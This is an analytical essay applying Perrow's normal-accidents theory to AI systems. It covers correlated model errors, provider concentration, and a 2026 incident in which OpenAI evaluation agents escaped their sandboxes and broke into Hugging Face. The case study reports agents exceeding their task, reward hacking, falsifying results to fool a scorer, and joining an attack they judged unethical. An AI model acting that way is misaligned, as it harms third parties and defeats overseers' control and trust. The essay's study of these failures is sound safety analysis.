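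The episode is a weak test of how much businesses depend on one model, because Fable 5 was three days old and few firms can have built much on it. The test would be much harder if a government withdrew a model that thousands of firms had used for a year and written all their instructions around.

After the return, falling back on another model also caused complaints. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks requests resembling the reported trick and redirects them to Opus 4.8, and warned that it might also catch some legitimate coding tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, saw Fable 5's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the filter. Nobody has independently verified those results, but they illustrate a general problem with automatic substitutes, which keep a service running but change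 how it behaves.

### How far substitutes help

A customer who rents a model can usually switch to another, since several companies sell models that can handle most office work. Routing software can send each request to whichever model is available. A firm can also run its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and that copy will keep working if the maker has an outage or withdraws the model. Few of the industries Perrow studied had comparable backups. A chemical plant that loses its heat exchanger, for example, can't send its hot liquid to another company for cooling.

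This is a good reason to call the arrangement loosely coupled for loss of service, but only if the substitute is ready beforehand. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Understanding and Managing Complexity Risk* describes a fire in March 2000 at a chip plant in New Mexico. The Swedish company Ericsson needed millions of chips from the plant for a new phone and had not recognised it as a bottleneck. The shortage eventually drove Ericsson from the phone market, which it later re-entered with Sony, while its rival Nokia flourished. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* gives similar advice about computing, which is to have redundancies in place and to test and train on them before a disruption. The shop would have to test its instructions and help pages on a second model in advance, and again whenever either model changed.

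A badly handled switch to a backup can also do harm. Perrow's draft describes how, in February 2007, the computer that reported the Dow Jones share average froze for an hour, and traders thought the market had steadied. Technicians noticed the fault and switched to a backup, which had not caught up and showed the average 200 points below the last report. To traders this looked like a 60-second crash, and they panicked.

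Capacity is a harder problem. If every customer of a large provider moves to its main rival in the same ten minutes, the rival may not have enough servers for all of them. Rausand calls this a cascading failure, in which one item fails and shifts its load to its neighbours until they fail as well. Cloudflare had a small version of this problem during its recovery, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its control panel.

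AI providers don't always have much spare capacity. A week after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic was about to remove it from ordinary subscriptions, though it postponed the change after complaints. An Anthropic engineer said the company planned to restore the model to those plans when "capacity allows", according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). A provider that can't always serve its own subscribers would probably struggle to take on a competitor's customers without warning.

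Diversity also has drawbacks. One objection, published in Communications of the ACM, was that independently developed systems often fail to work together, so requiring a mix of operating systems could reduce reliability. The same may be true of models. A company that uses three models has to test for the quirks of each, and its whole system also depends on the router that chooses between them.

### The same mistake everywhere

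Substitutes give much less protection against shared behaviour. Staff have no reason to switch while the model seems to be working, and the replacement may make the same mistake.

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Much of the research on it goes back to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which showed that firms can be worse off when they all use the same algorithm to hire. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) focused on the applicants. If all employers use the same software, they may all reject the same person.

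Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. For pairs of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

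Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A customer evidently can't tell from the brand names whether a backup is independent.

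Other tests have found similar overlap in models' errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 100 per cent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how this affects a vote among models, the remedy that Patel and colleagues propose for agents. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the vote did not always select it. If the 15 models had been independent and each right three-quarters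 of the time, a majority vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

These figures may overstate the problem. If a test's answer key is wrong, models that know the subject will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, and the most accurate models will agree most. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. But a tempting wrong answer would do the same harm to a firm that relied on the vote, whatever made it tempting.

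A figure like 60 per cent is also easy to misuse. An agreement rate is not b, because it ignores every question that only one model got wrong. Suppose two models each get 100 questions wrong out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions, and 60 per cent agreement means about six identical mistakes. If they fail on the same 100 questions, the same rate means 60 identical mistakes. Putting 0.6 into the formula as b, with q still at 0.05, would give a 3 per cent chance that three models all fail together, and nothing in these studies supports that number. To estimate b for outages, an analyst would have to count, from the providers' outage records, how often they went down for the same reason.

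Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or about 0.3 per cent, would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model chosen at random from a set of 20, around 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75 per cent would get none.

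The simulation gave every firm the same job description, which makes their choices more alike than they would be in a real market. It also measures how similar the choices are without testing whether they are right, and 20 perfect judges of the same job would all reject the same 75 per cent too. Economists disagree about the overall harm. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more of them to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the total welfare that one kind of hiring market can lose, and finds no grave risk. A few people could still be seriously harmed if every firm rejected them for the same mistaken reason.

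### Perrow's case against concentration

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow turned from single plants, ships and aircraft to the dangers of a society concentrating too much in one place. According to the review in American Scientist (2008), he traced America's vulnerability to concentrations of energy (such as dams and stores of toxic chemicals), population, and economic and political power. He expected organisations, executives and regulators to keep failing despite any reforms. He therefore proposed to "shrink the targets" by making organisations smaller and spreading out people and hazardous installations, so that each failure would do less damage.

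Perrow's draft on software applies the same idea to hospital records. The US Veterans Administration had a decentralised computer system that between 5,000 and 10,000 of its doctors and nurses helped to program in their spare time. When Hurricane Katrina disabled local hospitals in 2005, the rest of the system kept working, and staff could still open the records of more than 40,000 displaced veterans. The agency then began to centralise the system. In August 2007 a single failure took down 17 medical facilities for a day, and retrieving vital information took weeks. The case is suggestive, but Perrow chose it to support his argument and didn't report how often the old local systems had failed.

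American Scientist objected that spreading out people and installations only moves the risk to another place, another time or someone else's budget. It also said Perrow had ignored the forces that create concentration. Both points apply to AI. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and a rule in favour of small developers would not make it cheaper. A hundred small developers might also test their models less thoroughly than three large ones. There would probably be more faults in total, but each would reach fewer people.

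A similar argument arose after 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows installations, grounded planes and cut hospitals off from medical records. An insurer estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, according to ProMarket. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said such incidents showed that concentration can create fragile systems. ProMarket's article responded that regulation is no substitute for better design and engineering. These positions are compatible, because better testing would have made the faulty update less likely and a smaller market share would have limited how many machines it reached.

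Many systems on the same few models belong on the complex side of Perrow's chart, because one fault can affect businesses that don't know they have anything in common. When service is lost, coupling is loose for a business that can wait a few hours or switch to a substitute it has tested, and tight for one that can do neither. Coupling would become tighter for everyone if a large provider failed and all its customers turned to the same rival.

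When many businesses use the same model, coupling still depends on what each business allows the model to do, as it does for a single agent. If the model issues refunds, an error could send money from thousands of shops in one night. Each shop would be no more tightly coupled than with its own agent, but the catastrophic potential would be thousands of times larger.

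## The 2026 agent break-ins as a test case

An attack in July 2026 tests Perrow's main prediction better than the failures at Replit and Amazon do. During an internal evaluation, agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

The attack is also unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and the victim published its own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts and could remove non-public information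 from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed no case where the model lied to them but could not rule this out.

### How the attack developed

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can produce a working attack on a piece of software with a known flaw. OpenAI runs it with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. Each agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Agents sometimes need to install standard software, so OpenAI supplied it from an internal server that the sandboxes shared.

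In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. In late June they took administrator control of the server, and on 4 July their traffic brought it down. OpenAI replaced the server, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

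Agents reached the internet again the next day through a different weakness and started new message boards. In the three hours after the main board's first message, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages there, nearly seven a minute. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

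Many of these agents had probably been given impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers without doing the tasks. They held the answers back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got them, although OpenAI's version had no such check.

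Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions online. If the outside investigators are right, 700 agents broke into another company to get around a check that didn't exist.

The direct damage was limited. According to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to such evaluations. The agents also copied four private code repositories and collected many of Hugging Face's internal credentials.

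### Several failures, and how they combined

The break-ins involved several failures. ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, the agents shared one credential for the server, the server had flaws that its maker didn't know about, and Hugging Face's data-processing software had weaknesses. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages from other agents.

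It is less clear that nobody could have anticipated how these failures would combine. The server is a common-mode connection of the kind Perrow described. OpenAI had set it up partly as a precaution, so that sandboxes would not have to contact the internet themselves, but agents that were supposed to be isolated could find each other there.

Replacing the server also left a connection that no network diagram would show. The research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack had been in training while the earlier message board was running, and the new server erased the old messages but not what the model had learned. OpenAI thinks that training had rewarded this kind of improvised collaboration and probably made the model more likely to come up with a message board. If so, a fault from May reached the July evaluation through the model's weights. The link is plausible but unproven,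 since the agent that started the main July board seems to have arrived at the idea through its own experiments.

But OpenAI had anticipated part of the sequence. Its network controls were meant to stop unauthorised connections, and by July its staff had already seen agents escape through this server. The escape by itself is therefore close to a component-failure accident.

The scale and organisation of what followed were much harder to foresee. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the rest, and recruiters pressed agents to volunteer if they had little budget left. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an automated agent collective attacking without authorisation.

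### Nine days without an explanation

Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the software server, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

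OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and warned the company. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials after the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation, so each company had part of the explanation.

This confusion meets Perrow's condition that people don't understand what is happening for some critical period, but it did less harm than the confusion at Three Mile Island. The reactor operators made the accident worse because they misread it, whereas Hugging Face could lock out an attacker without knowing who it was. The main harm was at OpenAI, where evaluations continued. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the server.

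Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own equipment.

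Wijk and colleagues independently describe a similar problem, in which OpenAI's filters interfered with their analysis until the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

This is a good small example of interactive complexity, because a safeguard in one company's product obstructed an emergency response at another. The safeguard played no part in the break-in, though, and Hugging Face says its AI analysis still took hours instead of the usual days. A smaller company with no model of its own ready to run might have lost much more time.

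### Whether unnoticed days count as slack

Over a weekend, the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrative access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after first running commands on one of its servers. Thirteen hours is much longer than the minutes that reactor operators had, but the extra time helps only if someone is on duty and gets an alert. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

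OpenAI had much longer, and its staff saw several warnings.

| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **About 26 May** | An internal team observed activity on the message board and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
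| **5 July** | Responders found that agents had administrator control of the server | They replaced it, and evaluations resumed two days later |
| **19 July** | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the new server | They began to stop the evaluation five and a half hours later |

Days when no one could have noticed the fault don't count as slack. A family asleep in a house with a gas leak doesn't have eight hours of slack just because the gas takes eight hours to reach a dangerous level.

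But some people at OpenAI had noticed in June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They could have stopped the evaluation without losing much, an option the operators of an overheating reactor do not have. OpenAI failed to use this slack, but its existence means the system was more loosely coupled than the speed of the final attack suggests.

Information provides less slack when the wrong people hold it. The June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders of incident response in early July did not recognize its significance. The company also says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This claim deserves some caution, because an alarm is easier to design for an attack that has already happened. If the claim is even roughly right, people could have stopped the attack in time.

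Hugging Face may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### System accident or security lapse

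*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank FAI, applies Perrow's term to the attack but uses it loosely, for almost any surprising failure of complex infrastructure, and doesn't examine how the failures combined. It also claims that the truth came out weeks later in a conference talk, although OpenAI had disclosed its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

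A stronger argument for calling the break-ins a system accident is that many of the decisions were reasonable when people made them. A shared software server kept sandboxes off the open internet. An alert about hacking may not look like an emergency when it comes from a hacking test. After the July outage, engineers fixed the weakness they had found, but the agents used another that nobody knew about. This pattern resembles Snook's account of the helicopters shot down over Iraq.

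The case for calling the break-ins an ordinary security lapse rests partly on missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new but its techniques as familiar, and it draws old lessons from the incident, such as isolating whatever executes code and limiting what each credential can do.

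Perrow's own examples point both ways, since he blamed management for *Challenger* and Bhopal but still counted Three Mile Island as a system accident.

The time available to intervene seems to me the best test of whether the attack was a system accident, because Perrow's prediction depends on tight coupling as well as complexity. The system was plainly complex, but OpenAI had weeks in which it could have stopped the evaluations. The attack is therefore better described as a preventable accident in a complex and fairly loosely coupled system than as a system accident like Three Mile Island.

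The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was not the only breakout. FAI mentions a growing list of disclosures from AI companies about agents leaving their sandboxes. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular as separate from this one.

Each case needs its own classification. Suppose engineers mistakenly leave a test environment connected to the internet, and an agent following instructions to attack a practice target attacks a real company instead. That would be a component-failure accident, even if the damage were worse than at Hugging Face, because a designer could anticipate the whole sequence.

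### Parts that look for gaps

Schneier contrasts the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. A graduate student wrote the worm to gauge the size of the early internet, but a mistake in his code made it overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The worm followed its author's program, while OpenAI's agents tried different approaches, told each other what worked and changed their plans. When one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in within hours.

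This difference is why the attack is called an alignment failure, meaning that the models pursued something their developers had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company's technical report traces the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent found that it could gain full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and earned a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

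On this reading, fixing the server would not have been enough, because a model that has learned to work around obstacles will try another route. However, the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI. METR had wanted investigations of such incidents to examine whether training reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder, but that question was outside the scope of its staff's investigation at OpenAI.

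The transcripts are more troubling than early accounts, which made the agents look merely overenthusiastic. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because it would help the group's research. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Some agents sacrificed their own scores, which simple eagerness to pass a test cannot explain.

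System accidents are rare because small failures have to line up by chance, as the cracked coffee pot and the loaned key do in Perrow's breakfast example. An agent that searches for weaknesses can make such failures line up, and Perrow's theory was not built for such components.

Suppose three safeguards protect a target, and an attempt gets past any one of them one time in 20. An attempt that has to pass all three at once succeeds with probability (1/20)³, or one time in 8,000. If agents can instead record each success and start the next attempt from there, they need an average of 20 attempts per safeguard, or 60 in total. These numbers are invented, but the message board gave OpenAI's agents this advantage, because one agent could post a working credential or technique and the others could build on it.

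Agents can also tamper with the instruments. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled people because it was poorly designed, whereas these agents studied how to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently all small tests. The reasoning they saw was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with those transcripts unless OpenAI means different logs.

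A defender of Perrow could reply that his theory has always had room for parts with purposes, since operators have goals, take shortcuts and work around rules. An agent that explores its surroundings could count as a source of extra complexity, because it creates connections that nobody planned. I think this is partly right, and the shared server shows that the usual questions about connections are still worth asking.

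But two systems with the same connections and the same slack can behave very differently if one contains an agent that goes beyond its task more readily. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from its commercial coding product, and found that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. Better instructions would barely change the system's place on Perrow's chart, because the shared server and the staff's response time would stay the same. Anyone placing agents on the chart should therefore record separately how readily they go beyond their task, just as catastrophic potential is recorded separately.

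## Whether design and organisation can lower the risk

Perrow thought that better design and management could make system accidents rarer but never rule them out, for two reasons. First, new safeguards add parts, which can interact in new ways. Second, a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs opposite styles of management, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires them to obey a central plan quickly.

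### When a safeguard becomes another part

*Normal Accidents* mentions a Ranger space probe that reached the moon with its power supplies drained because a testing device, which engineers had fitted for safety, had short-circuited. Perrow also cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-mode failures on "adding complexity to system designs". Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

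Backups also change how people behave. Each booster joint on the *Challenger* shuttle had a second rubber ring in case the first failed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the spare ring helped convince managers that a launch in cold weather was safe. But the failure of the first ring caused the second to fail.

Suppose the online shop adds a second copy of the same model to check each refund its agent proposes and block any that look wrong. This monitor will catch some mistakes, but the two copies are likely to misread the same things, so by the common-cause formula the backup adds little. An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's message can target both copies, because the monitor has to read the message too. When the provider updates the model, both copies change on the same day.

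The monitor can also cause new failures. Suppose it holds a genuine refund for a second look, and the agent gets round the hold by sending the money as two smaller payments. If the monitor then releases the original, the customer gets paid twice, and staff have to work out which model did what. They may also have stopped checking refunds themselves because the monitor was there. OpenAI's shared software server was a real precaution that backfired, because it gave supposedly isolated agents a point of contact.

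These cases show that safeguards can backfire, but not that they do more harm than good overall. Accidents that a backup prevents leave little trace, so it is hard to compare their number with the number it causes. The effect also depends on what the safeguard can do. A monitor that can only stop a refund and call a person can cause trouble in fewer ways than one that can rewrite the refund and send it.

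### Who gets to stop the agents

Perrow's two properties make conflicting demands on management only when a system has both. Engineers can write a dam's emergency plan in advance because they understand how dams fail, and a university can leave decisions to its departments because few of its problems need an immediate response. For systems like nuclear plants, Perrow wanted operators to obey orders instantly and also to be free to ignore the manual, but "we could not find a way to have both". He mentioned strict, authoritarian control as a possible solution, but suspected it would not be benign.

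A provider-wide shutdown would raise the same conflict for AI. Suppose an update makes a model send some payments twice at thousands of businesses. Each business sees only a few odd payments. The provider can see the pattern and stop every agent at once, but it doesn't know what each agent is doing at that moment. Most shops would be unable to process refunds for an evening, while a telecommunications company whose agent is halfway through moving traffic off failed equipment might lose part of its network. Only the company's engineers would know this, but if the provider waits to hear from every customer, the double payments continue all night. Anthropic lacked this kind of local knowledge in June 2026, when it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

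Making some decisions in advance can help. The provider decides when to send a stop signal, and each customer decides beforehand what its agent will do when it receives one. The shop's agent stops immediately, while the telecommunications agent finishes its current move and starts no others. But this works only for faults that someone has anticipated. If the fault has corrupted the move itself, the agent should not finish it.

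On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but Leveson and colleagues point out that this authority only allows a move to a safe state. Sending a plane round again is nearly always safe at sea because there is little other traffic. It may not be safe at a busy airport, where pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, a company can let anyone switch off a chatbot that answers product questions, but it needs to be more careful about who can switch off an agent that other systems are waiting for.

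### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, which run hazardous technology with very few accidents. They found that the chain of command handled routine work in these organisations, but in a crisis decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. They also saw backups work well. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing planes.

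*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises five habits that Weick and colleagues identified in high-reliability organisations. These organisations study near misses, and treat a long quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They employ people with different backgrounds so that they consider more than one explanation for a strange event. A small group always keeps track of what the whole operation is doing. Teams practise improvising together, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt work.

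It is less clear that these habits produce the good records. Roberts identified such organisations by whether they could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test, and that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. The researchers also chose organisations for their good records, so they may have missed others that had the same habits and failed.

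The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He documented a long series of near misses and thought they fitted Perrow's theory better. Leveson and colleagues note that a reader could also take the same history as evidence that the weapons were well defended.

A false alarm on 9 November 1979 shows how hard it is to choose between these readings. Screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, and the military put a thousand missiles on low-level alert. *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, attributes the alarm to coincidences that would have been difficult to predict, including a training tape that someone loaded just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. It supports Perrow's side that two unrelated faults combined to bring the country closer to nuclear war, but the staff also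 recognised the mistake in time, which supports the other side. To choose between them, we would need to know how many more things had to go wrong before someone launched a missile, which we can't determine from the history.

Dietterich applied this research to AI. He argued that people and AI systems together must function as a high reliability organisation wherever mistakes could be catastrophic, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't achieve this. His example is face recognition. South Wales Police used it at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91.3 per cent of the total. Dietterich thought that careful human checks could make this workable. An officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check. The software is equally unreliable in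 both settings, but the officer's situation is more tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense.

Perrow's first problem also applies to some of Dietterich's other advice. He wanted AI systems to monitor the human team for complacency and hubris, and to have the power to halt operations. That would add another control, which would depend on a judgement that is very hard to make reliably. He also recommended combining diverse models so that no single model's error is critical. This is sensible, but Kim and colleagues later found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

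### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in high reliability organisations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing". It helps that their technology hardly changes. In 2009, Leveson and colleagues wrote that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and that aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years.

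AI developers are nowhere near this. They learn what a model does mostly by trying it, and often replace it before they have finished learning. Anthropic's engineers misunderstood what the workaround they removed in August 2025 was doing, though it was less than a year old. Better management can't quickly fix this, because the knowledge doesn't exist yet.

Making safety the priority is also easier on a carrier in peacetime, where officers can cancel flights in bad weather and lose little. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the opposite in AI, where companies see themselves in a race, other people come to depend on products that are still in testing, and safety reviewers can't veto a launch. Most of the disasters it discusses come from other industries, so it doesn't show how common these problems are among AI developers. But OpenAI's July evaluation is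 a telling example because it was an internal test, which is about the closest thing an AI company has to a peacetime exercise. Stopping such a test disappoints no customers, yet responders had advised in June that a run did not need to stop.

The developers' record on learning from small errors is better. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of their own failures, which many chemical companies in Perrow's day refused to do. But an organisation can collect warnings without acting on them, as OpenAI did when it launched the GPT-4o update after testers had said it felt slightly off. Kroll and colleagues argue that, besides letting people raise concerns, an organisation has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive.

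Appointing an official critic may not help either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the role as a formality. A rule that certain objections block a launch until someone resolves them would be firmer, though it would sometimes delay a good model.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues, who come mostly from engineering, think both sides of this debate confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification for as long as it should under the expected conditions. A system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that reliably produces chemicals is still unsafe if it poisons people nearby.

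Their best example is the Mars Polar Lander. Lowering its legs during descent produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software's programmers had been told to assume that these signals meant the lander had touched down, so the software shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, software and engines had all worked as specified, so better parts or spares would not have saved it.

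The refund agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it is instructed to refund any customer whose parcel the courier reports as damaged. The courier starts marking every parcel with a dented box as damaged, which is correct by its own rules. The agent follows its instructions and refunds hundreds of people whose kettles are fine, yet it would still get full marks on a test of its accuracy.

Perrow is open to this criticism because he defined accidents in terms of failures. But he came close to accepting it when he discussed the shooting down of two helicopters over Iraq, which Snook called a normal accident without any failures.

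The criticism matters in practice because someone who thinks accidents come from failing parts will mostly add backups. Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that backups have limits, and call them one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They think he was too pessimistic because he overlooked the alternatives. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to be connected, or shape plugs so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Such changes often make a system simpler.

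Engineers can also limit the harm from accidents they have not foreseen. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. The shop could do something similar by keeping only £4,000 in the account that its agent pays from. At £40 each, 3,000 wrong refunds would cost £120,000, but the account would be empty after 100. The limit works whether the cause is a misread help page, a hostile customer or something nobody has thought of. However, it would also delay valid refunds if 500 customers were owed money for a faulty batch of kettles.

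This is a strong reply to Perrow when people can name the loss they want to prevent. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, people could have known that agents in a hacking test shouldn't reach another company, even without foreseeing the message board. Putting the necessary software inside each sandbox and leaving out the network connection would have removed that route, but it would also have meant more work whenever an agent needed a missing file. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model because customers find new uses for it, and each use may lead to a loss that nobody has listed.

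Leveson and colleagues' criticism of the chart itself is weaker. They argue that if Perrow were right, systems in his most dangerous corner would have the most accidents, but commercial aircraft have very few, and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. However, Perrow predicted only one rare kind of accident, so counting all accidents is a poor test. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as an example of accident-prone "manufacturing" that he had placed in the safest corner, but his chart puts chemical plants beside nuclear plants.

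Their argument is stronger when they quote a footnote in which Perrow admits he may have placed some systems on his chart partly by how often those systems had accidents. They would classify each design instead of each industry.

### Known faults in military software

*Machine Failing* raises a different concern, that people may blame complexity for accidents with simpler causes. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an American Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software made the battery less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it.

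In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had about four minutes between first seeing the plane on radar and deciding to fire. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing. The display gave the plane's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so the crew had to compare readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for adding the rate of change to the display. The Navy's 153-page investigation report mentioned the captain more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA.

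Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. They had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training exercises, and a Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem.

*Machine Failing* blames the way the military buys software. Contractors agree on the requirements first and let users try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive.

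Three weeks after the *Vincennes* incident, government auditors published criticisms of how the Navy had tested the ship's combat system. People looking back at an accident can usually find someone who warned about it, but hindsight doesn't fully explain these criticisms, because the auditors had done their interviews before the shootdown.

Some of the evidence still supports Perrow, because two of the errors look like surprising interactions. One reconstruction suggests that the *Vincennes* computer gave the airliner a new tracking number and reassigned its old one to an American plane that was landing at the time. In one of the 2003 cases, Patriot radars close to each other seem to have produced false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft.

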